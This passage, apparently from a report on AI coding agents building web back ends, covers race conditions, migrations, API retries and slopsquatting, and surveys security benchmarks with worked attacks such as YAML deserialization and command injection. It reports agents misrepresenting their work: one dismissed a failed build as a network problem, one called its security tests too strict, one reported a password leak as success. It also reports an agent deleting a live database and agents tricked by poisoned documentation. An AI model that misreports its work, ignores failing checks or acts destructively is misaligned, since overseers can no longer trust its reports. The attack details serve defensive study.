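UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 80
WHERE id = 7 AND balance >= 80;
```

The database lets only one request change a row at a time. B's command waits for A's to finish, finds a balance of 20 and changes nothing. The code must then check how many rows changed and pay out only if exactly one did.

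The other common fix is to lock the row by reading the balance with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` inside a transaction. B's read then waits for A to finish before returning 20, so B refuses the withdrawal. This works only if all code that withdraws money takes the lock before reading the balance, including code an agent adds later.

In the other half of their experiment, Kalumin and Deshpande stated all six rules in the prompt. Of the 60 answers, 40 added a condition to the command, 15 checked first and raised an error on a violation, four still checked nothing and one was empty. Many of the conditions resemble the conditional update above but are weaker. To enforce the limit of five students, a model typically counted an instructor's students and added another only if there were fewer than five. The count covers several rows, which the database doesn't lock, so two requests can both count four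 and both add a student. Some answers took locks, and one locked seven of the schema's eight tables to insert a single row, which is safe but makes other requests wait. Only one answer used PostgreSQL's general solution, a stricter setting in which the database cancels one of two conflicting transactions and the code tries again. Kalumin and Deshpande identified the races by reading the SQL and did not run the commands simultaneously.

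Models do better when a problem is explicitly about simultaneous work. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 Java problems in which several threads (parts of one program that run at the same time) share data. A tool then explored the possible orders of the threads' steps, within set limits, instead of relying on chance to expose a bad one. GPT-5 solved 77.4% of the problems on the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 67.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1%. The tool found race conditions in six of GPT-5's programs and deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, in two. But *CONCUR* left out problems that involve a database, and its prompts spelled out how the threads should interact, which the shop's owner doesn't do when asking for a cancel button.

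Finding a race condition afterwards can be harder than avoiding it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites evidence that leading models reliably spot races in small programs when the fault is in view. In the paper's own incidents, the agent had to choose what to read in a system of about 406,000 lines. Only the state of the running system recorded the order in which the steps had happened. The agent's wrong explanations fitted the evidence it could see.

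None of these experiments sent simultaneous requests to a complete back end that an agent had built, so they don't show how often a shop built by a current agent would pay out twice.

### Changing the layout of a live database

When the owner adds gift cards, the schema has to change while the database is full of real orders. A script that makes such a change is called a migration. Suppose the shop wants to rename the column `phone` to `mobile`. A careless migration deletes `phone` and creates an empty `mobile` column, so the stored numbers are lost. Some tools that generate migrations from ORM code make the same mistake, because they compare the old and new layouts and can't tell a rename from a deletion and an addition. A test that starts with an empty database doesn't catch the error because there are no phone numbers to lose.

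Migrations often come with a second script that reverses them. Here, that script would delete `mobile` and recreate `phone` as an empty column. This would restore the schema, but only a backup could restore the phone numbers. A safer migration adds the new column, copies the data and leaves the old column in place until the new code has run for a while.

*Safe by Accident* provides the most direct evidence on generated migrations. One of its tasks was to add a column for slugs (the readable part of a web address, such as "blue-teapot") and fill it in for existing rows. Python's SQLite library doesn't automatically open a transaction for a schema change, so if the script crashes after adding the column, a simple rerun can fail because the column already exists. Across the ten models, 53% of the working solutions were unsafe, and for the local models, 98% were. The task tests only interrupted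 migrations, so it doesn't show whether an uninterrupted one destroys data.

How often current agents write migrations that lose data remains unmeasured, and most other research doesn't address the question. Dente and colleagues had each service create its schema when it started, so there were no old records to preserve. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) covers moving code from the database product Oracle to PostgreSQL, which is a different job from reshaping tables full of data. In that experiment, a program that copied the nearest training example beat every LLM-based system. Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database in 2025, but one incident doesn't show how often this happens.

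## External services and software packages

The crockery shop's code depends on other people's software. It uses packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). It also calls outside services, such as the payment company's. Somebody else decides which calls each package or service accepts and what information those calls need, and can change this after the shop opens.

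A model learns to use external software from code written over many years, which mixes several versions of the same package and includes nothing newer than the training data. Documentation helps, but it often describes successful calls in detail and failures only briefly. The agent also usually has to test without the real service, and if it writes its own stand-in, the stand-in can contain the same mistakes as the code. For example, if a payment service counts in cents but the agent writes both the code and the stand-in to count in dollars, a test refund of 50 passes as $50, while a real customer would receive 50 cents.

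### Calls from another version

In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a Python plotting package. It set the smoothing with `bw`, an option that this version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The task comes from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), a set of 328 Python problems, each written for a stated version of one of 26 packages. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

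| Model | Problem only | With documentation | With an error message and another try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.8 | 45.1 | 58.5 |

A search program picked three documents from a collection of 536 and added them to the prompt as documentation. It found only about half of the relevant documents on average, so the right documents may help more than these scores suggest. Error messages from a short test helped all five models more than documentation did. An agent gets such messages whenever it runs its code, and they seem to matter more than access to the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an agent with a search engine, solved 41.7% of the problems when it could only search and 55.3% when it could also run code.

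Those models are well over a year old. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested newer ones on 29 versions of the scientific packages PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that were the same in every version and 86.1 on functions that had changed. Telling a model which version the project used made no measurable difference. Giving it a description of the missing function, without the name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Part of that gain may come from learning what the programmer wanted, which isn't always clear from the surrounding code.

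The models seldom made up functions and more often chose a real one that was wrong for the purpose. When they had to list a function's parameters from memory, about 6% to 14% of their answers were for a different version.

Cipollone and colleagues gave the models no tools, but argue that agents have the same weakness, because an agent consults the documentation only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If an old call crashes, the agent sees the error and can look up the replacement. If the call still runs but the new version has changed a default setting, nothing prompts the agent to look. Looking up the documentation therefore probably fixes most crashes but fewer silent changes, although *LibEvoBench* did not test this on agents.

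### Requests to a web service

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) gives three reasons why a request to a web service is harder to write than a call to a function in the same program: the code has to identify the operation by an HTTP method and a long address instead of a short name, the details of the request go in several places, and the documentation is outside the project. The paper's benchmark has 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. In each task, a model completes a line of JavaScript, and the grader captures the resulting request before it leaves the computer and compares it with the correct one.

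Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* to measure the effect of documentation. Without documentation, the open models that could produce working code got 13% of the requests right on average, and GPT-4o got 58%. In 31% of cases, the open models combined a method and an address into an operation that the service does not offer.

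With descriptions of five likely operations in the prompt, the open models' average correctness rose to 22%, and inventions fell by 82%. The paper also reports that correctness more than doubled, which these averages don't support. The five descriptions included the right operation in 95% of tasks, so the models often made mistakes even with the correct documentation. One reason is that they copied optional settings they didn't need. For example, they kept adding `opt_pretty`, a debugging aid that Asana's documentation lists under every operation. When the prompt already contained the correct address, documentation made almost no difference to correctness.

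Maninger and colleagues also tried constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make the request violate the service's published specification. Invented operations and parameters fell to zero, but only 28% of the answers were correct. For example, a refund request can satisfy every rule of a payment company's API and still refund the wrong order. The experiment tested only models from the GPT-4o generation or older, and current agents would score far higher.

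Documentation solves only part of the authentication problem. It shows where to put the secret key that identifies the shop, but only the owner can get the key, and an agent that doesn't ask for it may fill in a placeholder, as in DAPLab's journal app. Testing with a simulated payment service that accepts any key won't reveal this mistake. The shop can also launch with a key for the payment company's test mode, in which no real money moves.

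### Services that refuse or don't answer

Maninger and colleagues' grader never sends the request, so it can't test how the code handles a busy or slow service. That handling depends on the code around the call, which can be wrong even when the call is correct.

Many services set a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time. Suppose the shop announces a sale to 5,000 customers through an email company that accepts 100 messages a minute. The owner's trial with three addresses works, but in the real mailing the email company accepts the first 100 messages and refuses the rest with error 429, "too many requests". Code that ignores the refusals loses up to 4,900 emails, and code that retries immediately makes the overload worse. Correct code waits for the time specified in the reply, or doubles its wait after each refusal. The mailing takes about 50 minutes, so it has to run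 in the background. An agent can find the limit in the documentation, but it has to think to check before any refusal has occurred.

A timeout is a limit on how long the code waits for a reply. Axios, the JavaScript library in Maninger and colleagues' tasks, has no timeout unless the programmer sets one. If the payment company stops answering, customers at the checkout wait indefinitely. On many servers, each waiting customer also occupies one of a fixed number of workers, and once all the workers are occupied, even people who are only browsing can't load a page. A programmer who adds a timeout also has to decide what the code should do when it expires.

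### A customer charged twice

Suppose a customer buys four mugs for $60, and the shop's code tries each payment up to three times:

```
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        return payments.charge(card, cents=6000, timeout=10)
    except Timeout:
        continue
```

The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives:

| Step | Shop's back end | Payment company | Total charged |
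|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for $60 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Charges the card and replies, but the reply gets lost | $60 |
| 3 | Gives up waiting after 10 seconds | | $60 |
| 4 | Asks for $60 again | | $60 |
| 5 | | Treats this as a new purchase and charges the card | $120 |
| 6 | Receives "paid" and marks order 1042 as paid | | $120 |

The shop's records show only one order and one payment, so the customer will probably be the first to notice the double charge. After a timeout, the shop knows only that no reply came. The payment may have failed, succeeded or still be in progress. Removing the retry doesn't solve the problem, because the customer then sees an error message and may pay again by hand.

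A few trial purchases are unlikely to reveal a checkout fault that charges customers twice when the reply to a successful payment is lost. If one reply in 10,000 is lost, a shop with 1,000 orders a day will charge a customer twice about every ten days, but ten trial purchases will have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the shop sends with the payment request and repeats on every retry. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.)

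```
key = load_or_create_payment_key(order)
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        return payments.charge(card, cents=6000, timeout=10,
                               idempotency_key=key)
    except Timeout:
        continue
```

At step 2, the payment company stores the key with the result. At step 5, it recognises the key and resends the stored result without charging the card again, so the customer pays $60.

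An agent can add a key and still handle retries incorrectly. If the code creates a new random key inside the retry loop, every retry looks like a new purchase. If it keeps the key only in memory, a restart before the retry loses it, so the code must save the key in the database before sending the first request. If the order number alone is the key and the bank declines a card, the payment company may return the stored refusal when the customer tries another card, so a deliberate new attempt needs a new key. Payment companies also tend to discard keys after a while, so a retry days later should first check whether the payment exists.

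An agent can learn from documentation that the payment company accepts idempotency keys and where to put them, but which requests belong to the same purchase is for the shop to define. Stating in the prompt that retries must be safe may help, as a similar statement did in *Safe by Accident*. The agent can also test for duplicate charges by using a stand-in for the payment service that records each charge, drops its first reply and then counts the charges.

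### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes tell people to install a package that nobody has published. By itself, this only causes the installation to fail. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore ask popular models many programming questions, note which package names they invent, and publish a harmful package under one of those names. When a model later suggests that name to someone who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on that person's computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

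Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often AI-generated code refers to packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named in the output of commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models generated 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

Churilov (2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 3.59%, so commercial models had hardly improved. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 was now in the same range, at 4.80%. 104 invented names were common to all five models, so an attacker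 who registered one could reach users of any of them. The models were tested without tools, and none is as recent as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

How often models invent software packages also depends heavily on the request. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that models running on a user's own computer invented packages in response to 0% to 10% of routine coding requests and 40% to 73% of requests designed to make them do so.

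Few invented package names are later registered. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, 25 were on a registry within about six months. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered its names no more often than the others (1 of 104, against 24 of 2,178). The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect from publishing the list. One of the 25 packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, which researchers may have registered as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

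Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, under names like those AI models invent. The resemblance doesn't establish that any model had suggested these names.

After a model invents a package name, people can also spread it by copying. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes `react-codeshift`, a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name came from a set of LLM-written skills (files of instructions for agents), and people had copied it into 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 with a harmless placeholder package. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, the package kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions,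 which is plausible but hard to prove from download counts.

### Whether looking up the name is enough

The simplest way for an agent to check that a package exists is to try installing it. If the name is unregistered, the installation fails and the agent can look for another package. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, so this check doesn't catch malicious packages.

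Agents that can search invent fewer package names. For *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web programming tasks to 11 models from 2025 and earlier, then repeated the ten worst tasks by hand with agents. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, with extra tools for finding documentation and searching the web, invented the fewest but still made some mistakes, such as recommending an npm plug-in as a Python package. Ten tasks is a very small sample, and an LLM wrote them. Some apparently asked for libraries that never existed, such as "WaveSocket", which would make even a careful agent perform badly.

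A web search can also fail to show whether a recommended name exists. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines recommendations of agent skills, which have their own registries. More than a third of the distinct names that agents recommended did not exist, although the researchers had told the agents to search first. A search for an invented name such as `text-editor-tool` finds plenty of pages about text editors, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill by that name. Adding retrieved information to the prompt cut the average rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Even then, the best-defended agent named the right skill only about one time in six, and in most of the other cases it gave no answer. Skills are much newer than packages, so these rates are weak evidence about npm or PyPI.

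Even a correct registry check shows only that a package exists, so an unrelated or malicious package also passes. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a model recommending `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The command works, but it installs an unrelated text formatter last updated in 2012 instead of the right package, `tabula-py`.

An agent does better to take a package name from the software's official documentation, but the documentation can be wrong too. Many companies now publish a file called `llms.txt` that tells agents how to use their products. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such files on 120 domains with references that nobody had claimed. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), the researchers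 registered a package name that one company's documentation already recommended, and in less than an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had found the name in that documentation and contacted their server.

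## Security flaws in code that works

A functional test sends a program the kind of input that ordinary users send. An attacker looks for input that nobody planned for. Suppose the crockery shop's website has a box where customers can type a sum, such as `4 * 15`, to work out the price of an order. The shortest way to write this in Python uses `eval`, a function that runs any Python expression:

```
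def total(text):
    return eval(text)
```

The code returns 60 for `4 * 15` and 54 for `4 * 15 - 6`, and a tester could try a thousand such calculations without finding an error. But `open("payment_key.txt").read()` is also a Python expression. A customer who types it into the box gets the contents of that file, if it exists, instead of a price.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal the flaw, because every sum gives the right answer. The flaw appears only when somebody enters text that isn't a sum, which the owner didn't mention in the request. Since security tests cover only some of the possible attacks, a joint pass rate is an upper limit on the share of code that both works and is secure, provided the tests are sound.

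### Attacks on complete back ends

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 392 tasks, made up of 28 small back-end services in each of 14 web frameworks. The grader starts each service in an isolated container, runs functional tests and then runs attacks written by security experts. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

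Those results are now out of date. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a functional pass rate of 81% and a joint pass rate of 60% in late 2025. They left out attacks that try to exhaust the server's memory or processor, because these often penalized code over limits that the task had never set. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports runs from October 2026 on the same 28 services in a single framework. Without any security advice in the prompt, 26 services worked and 17 of them also withstood the attacks, a joint rate of 61%. About a third of the working services were therefore still open to attack.

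Even 60% is too generous, because the original attacks miss many flaws. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same services, and kept an attack only if it succeeded against a flawed version of a service and failed against a repaired one. The new attacks marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the original ones did. For three services that handle files, the original attacks tried only path traversal, in which a file name such as `../../secret` leads out of the permitted folder. The new attacks also tried to slip an operating-system command into the input. A manual check of all 71 new attacks found only one that was unsound, so most of the extra flaws are probably real. However, the new attacks missed 164 insecure solutions that the original ones had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text.

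The same method produced 40 new services. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code for them worked 83% of the time, about as often as before, but it both worked and was secure only 36% of the time. For the ten largest services, with about five API operations each, the code also worked 83% of the time, but it both worked and was secure 25% of the time. A larger service gives an attacker more places to try, and the grader tested the ten largest for an average of 3.5 types of weakness, compared with 1.6 for the smallest.

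### Features that people once got wrong

BaxBench tests small services written from scratch. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from existing Python projects that average about 236,000 lines of code. For each feature, they found a past change that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix and deleted the whole feature. An LLM then wrote a request for the feature without mentioning the security risk. The functional tests come from the old version and the security tests come from the fix, so the original human code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests.

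Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness had the highest functional pass rate, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both functional and secure, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination of model and harness produced functional and secure solutions more than 12.9% of the time. These results are worse than they look because the prompts already included a general reminder to consider security.

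One of the features was Django's `verify_password`, which compares a typed password with the stored, scrambled version. The comparison is deliberately slow, to hinder anyone who tries millions of passwords. Django does the same slow calculation for usernames that don't exist, so that the response time doesn't show which usernames are real. The agent's function, however, returned "no" immediately for real accounts that have no usable password. The answer was correct, and the functional tests passed. But an attacker who times the replies can tell that a username with a fast reply exists, and can then target it with phishing or stolen passwords.

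Telling Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness a task was built around helped only slightly. The joint rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the functional rate fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. In another version, the agent first chose the relevant weaknesses from a list. It picked an average of 7.2 per task, although tasks had an average of only 1.1, and it still often missed the right one. The joint rate rose to 14.5%, but the functional rate fell by seven points, apparently because the agent concentrated on security and neglected ordinary requirements.

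Newer agents do better on these tasks. Endor Labs, which sells security software, uses the SusVibes tasks to rank agents in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness ranked first, with 84.9% of its solutions working and 24.0% both working and secure. The same model in the Codex harness scored 62.6% and 22.4%. Changing the harness therefore changed the share of working solutions by 22 points, but the share that were also secure by less than two.

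*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence. It tested five models from 2025 or earlier on writing 105 functions from 30 Java projects, given a description of each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced working code for 16.19% of the functions, and no model produced code that was both working and secure for more than 8%. With so little working code, the results reflect the difficulty of fitting a function into an unfamiliar project more than they reflect security. The sample is also lopsided, since 56.2% of the tasks concern a single weakness, log injection.

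Wang and colleagues scanned the code with CodeQL and had a panel of LLMs decide which of its warnings were real. They did not test the code with attacks. In a check of 89 warnings, only 44.9% of CodeQL's were correct, and the panel raised this to 81.7%. But the panel reviewed only what CodeQL had flagged, so any flaw that CodeQL missed counted as secure. Even so, on 18 tasks in cryptography and web security, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote seven working functions, none of which was counted as secure.

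### 150 real vulnerabilities

The most thorough of these benchmarks is the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench) from October 2026, which covers seven programming languages. Wu and colleagues started with 115 vulnerabilities that have a CVE, a numbered public record of one vulnerability in one product. Security experts built 35 more Java cases from vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. Each of the 150 cases became three tasks:

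- **Function:** the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, usually about 94 lines (the median).
- **File:** the agent rewrites the whole files that contained it, about 480 lines.
- **Repository:** the agent rebuilds a larger part of the project, about 2,480 lines.

The specification describes what the code must do and gives no security advice. The agent can build and run the project but has no internet access. When the agent stops, the grader runs an average of about 11 functional tests and 7 attacks, and the code has to withstand every attack.

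Most of the CVE cases came from an existing collection whose security tests were poor. Many searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The experts rewrote these tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't change its behaviour, and rejected any security test that this version passed. The original vulnerable code also had to fail the tests, and the repaired code had to pass them.

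Six agents each attempted all 450 tasks once, at the highest reasoning effort their models offered. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The figures are percentages. The last column counts a case only if the agent's code worked and was secure in all three sizes.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Functionality-security gap | All three sizes secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
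| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 66.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 64.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 67.3 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 65.8 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 55.6 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 74.9 | 2.0 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed by only two tasks out of 450, too few to rank them. DeepSeek had the smallest gap between the share of tasks where its code worked and the share where it was also secure, but only because less of its code worked. About a quarter of its working code was secure, the same as for Qwen and GLM. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate but the lowest share of tasks where the code both worked and was secure, so choosing among the six models by functional tests alone would have meant picking the least secure one.

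The tasks behind these rates all come from places where somebody once wrote vulnerable code. Most ordinary code carries no comparable risk, so the rates do not mean that three-quarters of the code agents write is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues also preferred difficult CVE cases, ranking them by the number of files and lines in the fix and by the size of the project.

The rates also don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The people who wrote the original code would score 0%, because the benchmark includes only code they got wrong. Agents would score 0% on a benchmark built from flaws they had introduced, and people would look better. A fair comparison needs tasks chosen without knowing who had failed them, with people and agents working under the same conditions. SusVibes has the same limitation.

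Two features of LSCBench could bias its scores in opposite directions. The attacks concentrate on the known flaw in each case, so they may miss other flaws and make code look safer than it is. The specifications could have the reverse effect, because an LLM wrote them while looking at the vulnerable code and their wording may steer agents towards the old design, although experts reviewed every clause to prevent this. Qwen's developers took part in the research, and Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and specifications, but its middling result does not suggest that it had an advantage.

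### How an uploaded file takes over an import

Kimi-K3's archive importer, the careful piece of work that passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four attacks, shows how little separates secure from insecure code. The importer reads YAML files containing settings. An ordinary file might contain this line:

```
timeout: 30
```

Kimi-K3 parsed the text with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which turns the line into a setting called "timeout" with the value 30. But YAML also allows tags that name a type of object, and an attacker can upload a file such as this:

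```
!!java.io.FileWriter ["/tmp/marker"]
```

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The importer unpacks the archive and passes the text to the parser, as it would with any other file.
2. The parser reads the tag and looks up the Java class `FileWriter`.
3. It creates an object of that class with the path from the file. Creating a `FileWriter` also creates the file it writes to.
4. The importer may now reject the result because it is not a list of settings, but the new file is already on the server.

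Two of the hidden attacks create files this way with different Java classes. The third writes the tag in a longer form, which would get past a filter that looks only for `!!`. The fourth makes the server contact a machine that the grader controls, and a real attacker could use such a connection to deliver more code.

The defence is to give the parser a `SafeConstructor`, which rejects these tags but still loads ordinary settings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the same unsafe call as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek's version never ran because it called a method that doesn't exist. The agent had dismissed a failed build as a network problem and submitted the code.

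The functional tests could not separate the safe parser from the unsafe one, since the two give the same result for every ordinary file.

### Local checks and unstated policies

Agents wrote some defences far more often than others. The table combines the six models, with rates in percent.

| Type of weakness | Example | Cases | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading past the end of a list | 24 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
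| Files and paths | A file name that leads out of the permitted folder | 24 | 89.4 | 24.3 |
| Injection | A command hidden in a text field | 40 | 86.4 | 23.9 |
| Deserialization (turning text into objects) | The YAML import | 7 | 96.8 | 19.0 |
| Access control | Cancelling somebody else's order | 24 | 91.7 | 18.3 |
| Input validation and limits | Cancelling forty mugs after buying four | 16 | 85.4 | 14.6 |
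| Server-side request forgery | Making the server fetch an address the attacker chose | 7 | 89.7 | 2.4 |
| Information exposure | Printing a password in a report | 8 | 88.2 | 0.7 |

Wu and colleagues explain the order by what the programmer has to know. A memory check is local, so the agent can see why it is needed from the code in front of it. In one task, from the image-reading library libheif, the agent had to write a function that follows references from one image to another. A damaged or malicious file may contain an image with no references. Five models checked for an empty list, which takes one line and is a normal part of writing such a function. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the check, as the original programmers had, and its program crashed on every malicious file.

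Command injection is often local too. In one Java task, the service had to run the system's `mount` command with paths that users had stored. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 put the paths into a command string and passed it to the system's command interpreter, which treats whatever follows a semicolon as a new command. A stored path of `/data; echo hello` therefore also runs `echo hello`, and an attacker could replace `echo` with a harmful command. The other four models passed the paths as separate arguments without using the interpreter, so the semicolon was treated as part of the path.

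Preventing server-side request forgery usually requires a policy, a decision about what the program may do, that the code does not contain. Suppose a supplier can add a product photo to the crockery shop by entering the photo's web address, and the shop's server fetches the picture. A malicious supplier might enter the address of a private page that only the shop's own machines can reach. The same code would fetch either one, so the programmer has to decide which addresses the server may visit in order to block the attack.

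In LSCBench, this happened with LocalAI, a program that runs AI models and installs them from an address the user supplies. The specification allowed this address to point to a file on the server. All six agents wrote code that opened whatever file the address named, including `/etc/passwd`, which lists the accounts on a Linux machine. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed to stop any of the 11 attacks. The real fix adds one check that the file is inside the models folder, which is no harder to write than the check in libheif, but nothing in the task indicated that other folders were off limits.

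The information-exposure case involves syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to write a nine-line group of settings, including a password. GLM-5.3 labelled the settings the same way as the neighbouring ones, which made syft print the password in its diagnostic output and in the component lists that users publish. The other five models did the same. Claude Fable 5 ran the program and reported that these settings appeared in the output, as if that were a success. The specification was partly at fault, because it described this group of settings as appearing in both places, but a cautious programmer would still have hidden the password or asked about it.

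The percentages at the bottom of the table are based on very few successes. The agents made 126 attempts at server-side request forgery tasks, and three produced code that both worked and was secure. For information exposure, it was one in 144. These rates could easily differ in another sample, but the gap between them and the rate for memory safety is too large to be due to chance.

The distinction between local checks and policies also leaves some results unexplained. Code injection, the flaw in the calculator with `eval`, often has a local fix, yet only 4.9% of attempts at those tasks passed both kinds of test, compared with 34.7% for operating-system commands. Even for memory safety, where the fix is also local, more than half of the working code was vulnerable.

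The flaw in the shop's cancel button, which lets any customer cancel order 1043 by changing a number, is listed as CWE-639, and the benchmark includes seven cases of it. Agents produced working code in 98.4% of attempts at these cases and code that was also secure in 19.8%. A small shop owner is more likely to need this kind of code than an image-decoding library.

### Larger tasks and different models

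The results give little evidence that agents neglect security more often when they have more code to write. Each cell below gives the rates for the function, file and repository tasks, in that order.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3 / 91.3 / 88.7 | 22.0 / 26.7 / 26.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0 / 88.7 / 84.7 | 20.0 / 23.3 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.7 / 90.7 / 80.7 | 22.7 / 22.0 / 21.3 |
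| GLM-5.3 | 94.7 / 88.7 / 78.0 | 24.7 / 17.3 / 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 / 75.3 / 61.3 | 22.7 / 15.3 / 16.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 96.7 / 92.0 / 85.3 | 18.0 / 12.0 / 19.3 |

Every model completed fewer of the larger tasks. Between the smallest and largest tasks, the joint rate rose clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, fell for DeepSeek and changed less for the others. Wu and colleagues describe the rate as level or rising for every model, but their own figures show a fall for DeepSeek. They suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the flawed original because the surrounding code was written to fit it, while an agent designing a whole module can choose a safer structure. That would explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement but not DeepSeek's decline.

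Claude Fable 5 wrote secure, working code for at least one of the three sizes in 57 of the 150 cases, but for all three in only 18, so success at one size was a poor guide to the others. An owner who sees an agent avoid a flaw once can't assume it will avoid it the next time.

The models often succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six produced secure, working code for 198 of the 450 tasks (44.0%), compared with 113 for Fable 5 alone. All six succeeded on 19 tasks, and exactly one succeeded on 62. Wu and colleagues conclude that a second model reviewing the first would catch more flaws. That is plausible, but the 44.0% depends on knowing afterwards which model succeeded, as pass@k does. Some of the gain may also come from having six attempts instead of one. Because each model tried each task only once, the experiment can't separate differences in ability from luck.

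Security experts read 20 failed runs from each model and found that the reasons for failure also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from their training data, including its vulnerability. Kimi-K3 implemented only what the specification spelled out, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, its output described the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to write code that allowed everything when the specification was ambiguous. Because some models reproduced old code, the benchmark's rates are even less applicable to new software, which has no flawed original in the training data.

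Longer runs did not produce safer code. Fable 5 took the fewest turns and had the highest joint rate, while Qwen, GLM and Kimi took about twice as many turns. (GPT-5.6 Sol's harness counts turns differently.) For most models, secure and vulnerable solutions took about equally long, which suggests that the agents usually avoided or introduced flaws when they wrote the code and seldom found them by checking it afterwards.

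### One sentence about security

Wu and colleagues then ran four of the models again with one sentence added to every task, asking the agent to meet the functional requirements while keeping the code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Joint pass rate without the sentence | With the sentence | Change in functional pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 | −1.5 |
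| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 37.6 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 | −3.2 |

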